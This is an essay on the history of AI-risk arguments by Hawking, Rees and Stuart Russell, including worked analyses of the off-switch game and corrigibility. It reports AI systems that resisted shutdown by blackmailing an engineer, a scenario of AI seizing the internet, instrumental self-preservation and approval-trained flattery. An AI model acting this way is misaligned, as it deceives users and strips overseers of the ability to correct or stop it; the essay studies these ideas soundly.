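The first question came from a teacher of AI who kept having what he called "The Terminator Conversation" with his students. He told them that software has no motives or evil morality, that it ruthlessly optimises a function people wrote, and that the real danger is unpredictable behaviour in code nobody fully understands. He asked whether Hawking disagreed. Hawking said the teacher was right and that the media often misrepresented what people had said. He said the real risk was competence, not malice, because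 a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals didn't match theirs. He compared such an AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill because the valley has to fill with water, not because they hate ants.

The ant analogy largely supplies the premise missing from the op-ed. It shows how a capable agent can destroy something without hostility, and it doesn't depend on the machine being conscious. But people, unlike the ants, would be designing the more capable agent and could try to give it goals that take them into account. Hawking wrote only that there would be trouble "if" the goals were not aligned.

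One user asked Hawking whether an AI would have a drive to survive at all. Another, a biologist, suspected that he was treating AI as a new species competing for the same resources, and objected that species compete only because natural selection has favoured reproduction for billions of years. This was a fair objection to what Hawking had told the BBC. He agreed that an AI designed by people could in principle have any goals. But he cited the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop the instrumental goals of surviving and acquiring resources, as steps towards whatever else it wanted. This could harm the people whose resources it took.

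That answer replaced an analogy with a reason why a machine could compete with people without resembling an animal. The argument came from the singularitarian world. Omohundro had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2007, and Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made the same point in 2010. Hawking brought their argument to a far larger audience and credited Omohundro.

Hawking wrote that AI researchers did not agree on how long human-level AI would take, and that nobody should trust a person who claimed to be certain that it would or would not come in the reader's lifetime. He thought the research needed to make it safe might take decades, so it should start early and not "the night before" somebody switched the machine on. On jobs, he thought that everyone could live in leisure if people shared the wealth that machines produced, but that most people would be miserably poor if the machines'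 owners successfully lobbied against redistribution. The trend so far seemed to him to favour the owners.

The Independent reported Hawking's remarks under a headline about AI wiping out humanity when it "gets too clever". The article itself quoted his line about malice and competence, and its opening explained that such machines might kill people by accident, so a reader who got past the headline would have understood him correctly.

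### The last speeches and the book

In October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Hawking (2016), in *LCFI Launch*, said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. He warned of misuse, such as autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many", and said that AI could also develop a will of its own that conflicted with humanity's. He recalled that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and said he was glad that somebody had listened.

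Hawking's phrase "a will of its own" was less clear than his Reddit answers. It could simply mean that a machine might pursue goals its makers did not intend, but most people will imagine a machine that wakes up and rebels, the misunderstanding that the teacher of AI had complained about.

In 2017 Hawking went beyond asking for research and suggested that some form of world government might be necessary to control threats such as nuclear war, biological war and AI, though he worried that it could become a tyranny. Abramson (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’*, reported the interview with The Times in which he made this suggestion. Hawking argued there that aggression had once helped people to survive but might now destroy them through nuclear or biological war. In this argument, the danger comes from human instincts, and AI is one more powerful tool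 that aggressive humans could use. Emily Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that in November he told the magazine *Wired* that AI might replace people as a new form of life able to improve and copy itself.

Hawking died in March 2018. *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, which his family and colleagues completed from his archive, came out that October. Its chapter on AI, "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?", is assembled from the earlier texts. The earthworm comparison comes from the Google talk, the anthill comparison from Reddit and the alien comparison from the op-ed. A paragraph on how the field had come to focus on intelligent agents is based on an open letter on AI research that FLI published in January 2015.

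Other lines seem to come from the BBC's news report. The reporter summarised Hawking as fearing the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans, and the same words appear in the book in the first person. A little further on, unnamed "others" believe that people can control the technology "for a decently long time", which is Rollo Carpenter's reply with his name removed. Whoever assembled the chapter apparently worked from the press coverage as well as Hawking's own files.

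The patchwork also weakened the chapter's argument. A few paragraphs apart, the chapter describes a machine with a will of its own and a machine that harms people through competence, and it doesn't reconcile the two. It also leaves out Omohundro's point about survival and resources. The omission matters most at the end, where Hawking takes up the most common objection, that people could always pull the plug. He answers with an old joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it replies that there is now and fuses the plug. His Reddit answers had included a serious reply, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

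Not all reviewers were impressed. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) quoted the science writer Michael Brooks, who found the remarks about AI "curiously prosaic". Mind Matters is run by the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and has its own reasons to play down claims about thinking machines, but Brooks was right about much of the chapter. The World Economic Forum, like many outlets, gave more prominence to Hawking's prediction that genetic engineering would produce a breed of superhumans.

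Hawking added little to the theory of AI risk. Good had already described the intelligence explosion and Omohundro the basic AI drives, and some of the best phrases may have been Tegmark's. Besides his name, Hawking contributed practical help. He was a founding member of the Future of Life Institute's advisory board, and Tegmark recalled in the institute's obituary that he sometimes answered emails faster than Tegmark's own graduate students. He also had a gift for putting difficult ideas into a few plain words, which his disability had forced him to practise for decades. His sentence about a machine that redesigns itself reached people who would never have read Good.

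### Rees and the arithmetic of disaster

Rees came to the subject earlier and by a different route. He was Astronomer Royal from 1995, president of the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of science) from 2005 to 2010, and a member of the House of Lords. In 2003 he published *Our Final Century*, a survey of the ways science might go disastrously wrong. He later recalled that he had put a question mark after the title, but his British publisher removed it and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

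The book is best known for Rees's forecast of no better than even odds that "our present civilisation" would last to the end of the century. CSER, in its summary of a podcast interview with him, gives this as a 50 per cent chance that human beings will survive past 2100. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, retold it in much the same form for a popular science site. Both versions are gloomier than what Rees wrote, because a civilisation can collapse and leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

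In the book, Rees wrote about machines cleverer than people, but he was more worried about biology. Like Joy, he thought new technologies would let a small group, or one careless laboratory, do harm that had once required a state. He publicly offered to bet that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020.

Rees argues that people worry about familiar dangers such as air crashes and traces of chemicals in food, which kill relatively few, and neglect events that have never happened but could kill billions. He often reminds audiences that an unfamiliar event is not necessarily an improbable one. Even an improbable disaster may deserve a lot of attention, for the same reason that people insure a house that will probably never burn down.

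Suppose that one danger has a one in ten chance of killing a million people this century, and another has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives the expected loss:

- 1/10 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 deaths
- 1/1,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 deaths

The second danger is a hundred times less likely, but its expected loss is eighty times greater. If a small research group, at the cost of a few salaries, could reduce its probability by a tenth, from ten in ten thousand to nine, it would save 800,000 lives on average.

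In his book, Rees discussed a real case of this kind. Before the particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State opened in 2000, some people feared that its collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists put the chance below one in fifty million. With six billion people alive, that limit still allowed for an expected loss of up to 120 lives, more than most committees would accept for an experiment in pure physics.

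Rees also thinks that counting only the people alive today understates the loss from human extinction. He has borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a disaster that kills nine-tenths of humanity and one that kills everybody. The second kills only a little over a tenth more people, but Rees considers it incomparably worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

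The method's weakness is that the probability of disaster may be a guess. Physicists could estimate the danger at Brookhaven because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions in nature for billions of years. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines. If the one-in-a-thousand probability above were really one in a billion, the expected loss would fall from eight million lives to eight. And if people accept guesses, anyone who can imagine a terrible enough disaster can claim a share of the budget. The argument is most persuasive for modest spending on finding out how likely a danger is, because little money is lost if the danger proves unlikely. It does not give AI priority over other dangers, and Rees does not use it to do so.

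### Making the subject respectable in Cambridge

Rees lent his standing to this field years before the op-ed. In 2008, as president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, he wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford volume in which Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, contributed a chapter on AI alongside chapters by professors. Writing the foreword did not mean endorsing every chapter, but Rees was certainly not trying to keep Yudkowsky out of view.

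Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Price later said the idea began in 2011, when he shared a taxi with Tallinn at a conference in Copenhagen. Tallinn told him that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was struck that someone who knew so much about software could believe this, and introduced him to people in Cambridge, including Rees.

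Tallinn, a software millionaire, had become worried about AI by reading Yudkowsky's essays, so the concern reached Cambridge from the singularitarians through him. He provided the first money, and Price and Rees brought the university posts and reputation that the Singularity Institute had lacked.

Price told the Associated Press in November 2012 that the founders were trying to push the issue of AI risk forward in "the respectable scientific community". People tended to regard the risk as a "flakey concern", he said, but dismissing it was dangerous when nobody knew how serious it was or when it might arrive. He also said that machines could be dangerous without being malicious, if their interests did not include people. The op-ed that appeared eighteen months later needed this premise but did not state it.

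His reasoning has a circular element, which he seems to have recognised. Serious academics avoided the subject because it had a bad reputation, and it kept that reputation because they avoided it. A few people with secure reputations could break the circle by working on the subject in public, whether or not they had anything new to say. A famous name ordinarily lends prestige by making a claim more believable, but CSER's founders wanted it to make the question safe for younger researchers to study.

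### Machines as successors

Although Rees has a reputation for predicting disaster, he also thinks that intelligent machines may eventually replace people and spread through space, and that this might be a good thing.

Because the Sun is less than halfway through its life, evolution has more time ahead than it has had so far, and Rees thinks it would be strange if humans were its final product. He notes that machines are better suited to space than people because they need neither oxygen nor protection from radiation. In *On the Future* (2018), he imagined a few adventurers settling on Mars, far from any regulator, and altering themselves with genetic engineering and implants until they were no longer the same species. Their descendants might give up biological bodies altogether. He suspects that aliens, if they exist, may also be electronic.

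The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, the notes to a podcast by Daniel Faggella, gives the strongest version of this view. According to Faggella's summary, Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors, and thinks wasting the chance of such a future would be a greater tragedy than losing the species. The episode's title proposes that people step aside if the machines are conscious.

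Rees was more tentative when Manolis Andriotakis interviewed him for the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, in an article headlined *Μάρτιν Ρις*. He said that intelligence can reach a very high level without consciousness, which may be possible only in creatures with biological bodies. He thought it would be very sad if the robots that replaced people could not appreciate the wonder and beauty of the universe, but that people should welcome the robots' eventual dominance if they could appreciate it even more deeply than people do. He added that his views on this were still open.

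Rees's view of the future resembles transhumanism, the movement that wants people to use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. He shares its belief that humans are an early stage of something larger, and his conscious machines are like the descendants that Moravec hoped for. But he does not share its hope of escaping death. Kurzweil wants to survive until technology can keep him alive indefinitely. When Californian enthusiasts for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, tried to interest Rees, he told them that he would rather end his days in an English churchyard than in a Californian refrigerator. He would also like strict limits on genetic and cyborg modification on Earth, and he does not campaign for the future he describes. His speculation covers millions or billions of years, whereas Kurzweil expects to live to see the singularity.

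Rees and Hawking seem to disagree about whether it matters if people are superseded. Hawking used "superseded" as a synonym for disaster, while for Rees the loss would depend on whether anything conscious came afterwards. But nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, so people could hand over the future to machines that only appear to be. Rees also says little about how the change would happen. A slow succession over thousands of years, with people living out their lives undisturbed, would be very different from a seizure of power that killed everyone alive, even if the machines were equally conscious in both cases.

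### Rees on AI since 2024

Since 2024 Rees has repeatedly played down the danger that made Hawking's warnings famous. In a video for the research software company Digital Science, summarised by Kundu in *TL;DR Shorts*, Rees said that the hype was exaggerated and that it was better to worry about the harm when things go wrong than about a superintelligence taking over. He doubted that progress would continue at its present speed, because technologies tend to surge and then level off. For example, the first Moon landing came only twelve years after Sputnik, but human spaceflight has achieved little since. Airliners changed enormously in the fifty years between the first transatlantic flight and the jumbo jet, but have barely changed since.

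The comparison shows that rapid progress can stop, but it does not help predict when. An observer in 1960 who expected spaceflight to level off would eventually have been right, but would not have foreseen the Moon landing. Aircraft also stopped getting faster for reasons specific to flying, such as fuel costs and supersonic noise.

Rees went further on Keen On America, the writer Andrew Keen's interview podcast. The podcast's notes describe Rees as "very skeptical" about an AI takeover, a danger that the previous day's guest, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, takes very seriously. Rees ranked two other dangers above it. Someone could engineer a pathogen far worse than Covid in a small laboratory that no inspector would find, whereas nuclear weapons need large plants that are hard to hide. And if a cyberattack or a malfunction brought down the networks behind electricity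 and the internet, society might collapse within "two or three days". He thought a catastrophe in the next ten or twenty years was perhaps more likely than ever before.

Rees said much the same in an interview with Kathimerini after he stepped down as Astronomer Royal in 2025. Asked whether AI would ever reach the singularity, he said he did not believe so. He expected computers to become ever more powerful at calculation, and said that string theorists, who work with ten-dimensional spaces, would need them. But he said it was not at all obvious that computers would interact with the real world in the way Kurzweil imagines, an idea he called pure science fiction.

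In CSER's summary of the earlier podcast, Rees places AI among the foremost existential risks, which may only appear to be a contradiction. He told Andriotakis that the greatest immediate danger was people's dependence on worldwide networks controlled by AI, such as satellite navigation, air traffic control and supply chains, where a fault or sabotage in one place could spread through the whole system. AI is part of that danger even if it is no more intelligent than people and has no goals of its own.

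## Stuart Russell and the argument from wrong objectives

Stuart Russell's warning about AI is partly a criticism of his own textbook. He and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, and more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries now use it, according to *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* in the Hindustan Times. Students learned from it to think of an intelligent machine as one that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its objective, and Russell now believes that the danger starts with this definition.

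Unlike Hawking, Russell was warning about his own field, and he had something to lose. His AI course at Berkeley grew from 25 students in 1990 to more than nine hundred by 2019, and a professor whose subject is booming has little reason to say that it might be lethal. He continued to receive honours after his warnings. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, as his research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), noted in *Stuart Russell: The Biggest Event in Human History* (2021). The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Engineering both elected him in 2025. Other AI researchers did not always defer to him, and in 2016 he publicly answered one of them, Oren Etzioni.

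### How he came to the subject

Russell wanted to build intelligent machines long before he worried about them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls trying as a boy to make a programmable calculator intelligent, though it could hold only 36 keystrokes. He then wrote a chess program that filled a stack of punched cards two feet high.

Russell's doubts began when he read David Lodge's *Small World*, just after moving from Birmingham to Berkeley. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and they have never thought about it. Russell realised that AI researchers had never thought about what would happen if they succeeded either, and he ended the 1995 textbook with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" By his own account, it mentioned good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

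By the third edition, in 2010, Russell had noticed that the people who took the bad outcomes seriously were mostly outsiders, and he was reading their work. The edition names Omohundro as well as Yudkowsky, as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out in *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*. By 2013 Russell was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

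That November he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everybody dies, everybody lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, aliens arrive, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose superintelligent AI because it could help prevent the first and bring about the second and third, if they were possible. He then used the comparison with aliens and the line about the biggest and perhaps last event in human history, which both reappeared in the op-ed five months later.

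Russell, an AI researcher, thus seems to have supplied the lines that Hawking made famous, even if Tegmark drafted the article. The attribution rests on Russell's recollection six years later, and he explicitly claims only the sentence about the biggest event.

In April 2014 National Public Radio asked to interview Russell about the film *Transcendence*, which he had not seen. He was about to stop in Boston for a Defense Department meeting, so he took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing it. Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, shrank down in his seat when activists in the film shot a Berkeley AI professor. Once the op-ed appeared, he wrote, he was publicly committed to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

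Russell soon called for more than the op-ed had. CSER advertised a talk by him at Trinity College, Cambridge, on the warnings from Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. According to the abstract, some mainstream AI researchers dismissed these concerns, but Russell would argue for "a fundamental reorientation of the field".

### The quantities nobody mentioned

Russell published the core of his argument in November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists reply to one another's essays. He was responding to *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) complained that technical people had re-created religion in the form of a machine that would one day rule the world. Lanier thought that if small flying robots started killing people, it would hardly matter whether an algorithm or a gang of teenagers had sent them.

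Russell opened his reply, in a passage LessWrong reprinted, with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. Russell admitted that this proves nothing about AI. He also chose the case carefully, since physicists have worked on fusion power for decades without a comparable breakthrough. But the example does show that an expert's confidence that something is impossible is weak evidence.

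In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) described a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. He wrote that such a system will often set the other variables to extreme values, and that people may hate the result if they care about one of those variables. He compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

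Suppose a family asks a machine to plan its dinners as cheaply as possible, provided that everyone gets 800 calories. A menu settles at least five things: cost, calories, vegetables, variety and cooking time. The family has mentioned two of them, so n is 5 and k is 2. Say that 100 calories of rice cost 2p and 100 calories of carrots cost 20p:

- 700 calories of rice and 100 of carrots: 14p + 20p = 34p
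- 800 calories of rice: 16p

Vegetables cost a little extra and the goal gives them no value, so the machine leaves them out, though nobody told it to. The family eats plain rice every night. If the family adds a rule about vegetables, the machine will find the cheapest one and serve it every night. A careless human planner might have left in a few carrots by accident, so in this respect a better optimiser does more damage.

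*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, points out a limit to this claim. The claim is likely to hold when a machine has to push something as high or as low as possible, but it may not hold when the machine only has to reach some ordinary value. A family that asked for dinners costing about 50p a head could get any of thousands of unremarkable menus. The exception, named in the post's title, is minimising variance. A machine told to keep the cost at exactly 50p every night, with as little variation as possible, would have a reason to turn away guests.

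The meal planner is neither conscious nor hostile, and the argument does not require anyone to believe it is alive, so Lanier's comparison with religion does not apply. However, the family would notice the problem by the second evening and change the instructions. The same kind of error could end humanity only if people were unable to correct it.

### Why people might be unable to correct the machine

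In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model: people build an optimising machine, give it an objective and let it go. He found the same habit well beyond AI. In Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he told the psychologist Steven Pinker that economists, control engineers and statisticians also take the objective as given and do not ask where it should come from. His argument against the standard model has five premises:

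1. A machine built this way pursues the objective that people give it.
2. People cannot write down everything they care about.
3. A capable optimiser will sacrifice what they left out whenever that helps with the objective.
4. Almost any objective gives the machine a reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting it.
5. A machine more intelligent than people will succeed in stopping them.

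If all five premises are true, people lose control of a machine that is ruining things they value. The second and third premises give the reason an uncontrolled machine would do harm, which the op-ed had left out.

Russell's evidence comes partly from social media, where algorithms that select content are designed to maximise clicks. He argues that they do this by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. The mechanism is plausible, but he also lists the resurgence of fascism among its consequences, and fascism rose in the 1920s without such algorithms. The example works better as an illustration of how a simple program with a badly chosen objective could do harm on a large scale.

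The fourth premise is that staying switched on is an instrumental goal. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He argues that a machine needs no survival instinct to disable its off switch, so Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence is unnecessary.

How much reason a machine has to resist being switched off depends on its task. If a trip to the kitchen takes two minutes and the chance of an interruption is one in a million, the robot gains almost nothing by disabling its switch, and trying to might alarm someone. A machine with a task lasting years, whose owners are likely to change their minds, would gain a great deal. So the premise is more convincing for powerful machines with long-term goals than for "almost any objective".

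Russell's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, which had been the main reason for worry in the op-ed and in Hawking's speeches. He thinks an explosion would leave no time to solve the problem, but he also says that improvements in intelligence might bring diminishing returns and that there is no obvious way to prove an explosion would happen. Someone who finds an explosion far-fetched can still accept his argument, provided that machines eventually surpass people in some other way.

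### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell wants to replace the standard model with machines whose only aim is to give people what they want. He defines a machine as beneficial if its actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives. It cannot know in advance exactly what those objectives are, so it would begin uncertain about them and learn by observing what people choose.

Russell explained the idea to a general audience in the last of his Reith Lectures, which BBC Radio 4's *AI: A Future for Humans* summarises. He sees a similar idea in menus, market research and democracy, which are all ways to find out what people want instead of assuming it. Some listeners thought he was proposing to install a single set of correct values in machines. He denied this in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, saying that nobody he knew in the field thought there was such a set. But a machine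 that serves eight billion people must still decide whose wishes count when they conflict, and being uncertain about those wishes does not settle that.

The main technical support comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), a short paper that Russell wrote with three colleagues at Berkeley. It takes up a suggestion Turing made on the radio in 1951, that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

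The robot wants whatever is good for the human but does not know whether the action is good. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −10. Being off is worth 0. If the human knows which is the case and decides accordingly, the results are:

| Robot's choice | Action is good (0.7) | Action is bad (0.3) | Average |
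|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once gives 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. Waiting gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human vetoes the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore prefers to leave its off switch working, although nobody has ordered it to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a familiar theorem in decision theory, that free information (here, the human's decision) never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

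The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At a probability of 0.99 that the action is good, acting gives 9.8 and waiting gives 9.9. At complete certainty both give 10, and the robot has no reason to keep the switch.

### What the off-switch result assumes

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human judges correctly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7q − 3(1 − q), or 10q − 3, which exceeds 4 only if q is above 0.7. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, waiting is better only if the human's chance of being right exceeds the robot's confidence that the action is good. If the robot is 99 per cent confident, the human has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time, and this standard becomes harder to meet as machines improve.

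A robot should sometimes ignore the human, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. They also modelled an adult who occasionally errs when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the probability distributions in that model as typically unrealistic and gives a general solution in which the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The work grew out of a MIRIx workshop sponsored by MIRI.

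The game also assumes that the human has reasonably consistent preferences. In the LessWrong discussion of Russell's views, one commenter asked what function could describe an addict who phones his dealer knowing he will regret it the next day. A robot learning from this behaviour could conclude either that he wants the drug or that he wants to be free of it.

Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company selling such robots would therefore be under pressure to make them more confident than they should be.

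The most serious objection is that the robot may be able to learn what people want in some other way. Suppose that the human in the example is right 90 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 6. If the robot could disable its switch, study the human until it knew for certain whether the action was good, and then decide, it would get 7, so it would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model has this limitation, because it treats the human's decision as the only source of information.

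Critics know a more general version as the problem of fully updated deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites it from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. A machine that has already learned everything it can from people may still be uncertain, but it can learn nothing more by asking them, so it has no reason to wait for their permission. If it has learned their wishes correctly, this does little harm, since it will do what they want anyway. If its designers made a mistake in how it interprets people's behaviour, it may be confidently wrong, and it will resist correction just when people need the switch. Russell's remedy therefore depends on getting the learning right, which is an unsolved problem. It gives a machine a reason to accept correction while it learns, but does not guarantee that it always will.

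### What he owed to others

Very little in Russell's diagnosis was new. In *Human Compatible* he credits Wiener with pointing out the drawback of the standard model in 1960. He takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, and from Bostrom the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which a machine's intelligence rises astronomically within days or weeks. Russell also quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* against people who say that it is too soon to worry, because Bostrom had never claimed that a breakthrough was near.

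The claim about self-preservation comes from Omohundro, whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite. They also discuss a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and others on the "shutdown problem", which is how to design a machine that lets people switch it off and otherwise behaves normally. Soares's group tried adjusting the machine's goals, but the best they could achieve was a machine that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

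The Berkeley group's advance was to give the machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. A machine that treats the human as part of its environment expects the switch to be pressed at random, and gains nothing by leaving it in place. If the machine treats the human's decision as evidence about its own mistakes, it has a reason to let the human decide. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI had the same purpose, but the off-switch game was a small, exact model that other researchers were able to generalise and criticise.

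Russell also presented the risk as a problem for ordinary AI researchers. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had written about what a future superintelligence might do, which those researchers could dismiss as unrelated to their work. Russell told them that the fault was in the definition of AI they had learned as students, probably from his textbook.

Readers in the LessWrong discussion noticed how close Russell had come to MIRI's position. One thought that it would be a major accomplishment if MIRI had persuaded him, and that MIRI deserved some praise even if it had not, for having said the same thing before it was respectable. This looks more like borrowed prestige than displacement, since the outsiders' argument reached computer scientists through someone they respected, with citations.

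### Imitation humans

By November 2026 Russell was explaining the danger differently. At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit he said that from the late 1950s until about 2020 researchers had tried to create rational behaviour, meaning actions likely to serve one's own interests. Then they "started just imitating human beings" by training systems on huge quantities of human writing and speech. He called the results "imitation humans". Hindustan Times reported him as saying that because the people who produced the data want to stay alive, get rich, find a spouse and gain power, the machines are likely to have the same objectives.

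He said that current systems demonstrably have a "very strong self-preservation instinct". In experiments, systems that were led to expect a shutdown had searched the email of the engineer responsible, found evidence of wrongdoing and blackmailed him. Mint also quoted his larger scenario, in which AI systems do something very harmful, such as shutting down American air traffic control for weeks, and governments try to take them offline. The systems respond by taking over the internet. People could stop them only by shutting it down, which would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people.

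In 2019 Russell wrote that self-preservation did not have to be a built-in instinct, and "The Off-Switch Game" makes the same point in its opening lines. In 2026 he did call it an instinct, but he was not contradicting himself, because he was talking about a different kind of machine. His argument, though, started from the premise that people give a machine its objective, and nobody gave these systems the objective of staying alive.

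The experiments are weaker evidence for the original argument than they look. On the theory in *Human Compatible*, a machine resists shutdown because being off would prevent it from finishing its task. If today's systems resist because they learned to from human writing, the experiments do not confirm that theory. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations. A system that learned resistance from human writing should resist even when a shutdown would not affect its task, and should resist less if its training text contained less about people fighting for their lives. A system that resists only to get its task done should stop once someone else has agreed to do it.

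The new explanation also answers a biologist's objection to Hawking on Reddit that only natural selection makes creatures compete. A machine trained on human writing could pick up the competitive drives that natural selection gave the people who wrote it. But human writing also contains generosity, obedience to the law and parents who die for their children, and Russell's argument doesn't explain why a machine would acquire only the dangerous wishes. It might acquire none, just as an actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anybody. A system that imitates millions of people with conflicting aims may not adopt any of those aims as its own. The blackmail might have been that kind of performance, but it could harm an engineer in much the same way.

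The off-switch result applies even less to such machines. The robot in the game waits because its goal is to do what is good for the human. An imitation human that pursued survival for its own sake could be completely uncertain about people's wishes and still have no reason to defer to them. Russell proposes building a different kind of machine.

Russell had not expected the present kind of AI to get this far. He told Pinker in 2020 that deep learning, the technique behind these systems, did not seem to have what general intelligence needs, and that the field would stall unless it returned to its older ideas. At the summit, he relayed company chiefs' estimates that general intelligence would arrive between 2027 and 2030.

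The wrong-objective argument still applies to a later stage of training. In a late 2026 interview, reported in *TI pioneer* on ERR Novaator, the Estonian public broadcaster's science site, Russell described how companies take a system that has learned from human text and then reward it for answers that people like. Because the objective includes approval but not truth, the system learns to flatter users and tell them what they expect to hear, even when it is false.

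He told the interviewer that as a doctoral student he had never heard a lecturer mention ethics, and that in the first edition of his textbook he had missed the flaw in the standard model. He still recommends machines that are never completely certain of their goal, but he also wants every AI agent to have an off switch, a cryptographic code that a dangerous system could not crack, disable or delete by copying itself. In the 2016 game, the robot could always disable its switch, and the problem was to give it a reason not to.

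## The dispute over who counts as an expert

Russell had built his case on the textbook definition of AI, but many critics of the warnings ignored the argument and objected to the people making it. From 2014 to 2018, reporters mostly associated the danger with Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher.

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. In July 2017 TechCrunch asked him about Musk's claim that AI threatened human existence. Brooks named Hawking and Rees among others who had said this and objected that "they don't work in AI themselves" (reprinted in the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, 2017). People who did work in AI, he said, knew how hard it was to get anything to work as a product. The critics had prestige too, and the Argentine newspaper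 El Cronista called Brooks the greatest expert in AI in its headline about the interview.

Brooks left out Russell, who did work in AI and had signed the op-ed with Hawking three years earlier. He also said Rees had written a book about the threat, though Rees worried more about biology in that book.

Brooks had been making the complaint since November 2014, when he wrote on Robohub, in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, that the alarm came from high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI". He told everybody to relax and called worry about intentionally evil machines "pure fear mongering".

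Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he gave a February 2015 interview, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. The reporter, not Ng, described Hawking and Musk in the article as unfamiliar with current technology. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham 2016) reports that Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016.

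Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, complained about hype, not credentials. When Piatetsky (2014) asked him about Kurzweil's singularity in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, he replied that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". A year later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, he said that growth that eventually levels off looks at first much like growth that never does.

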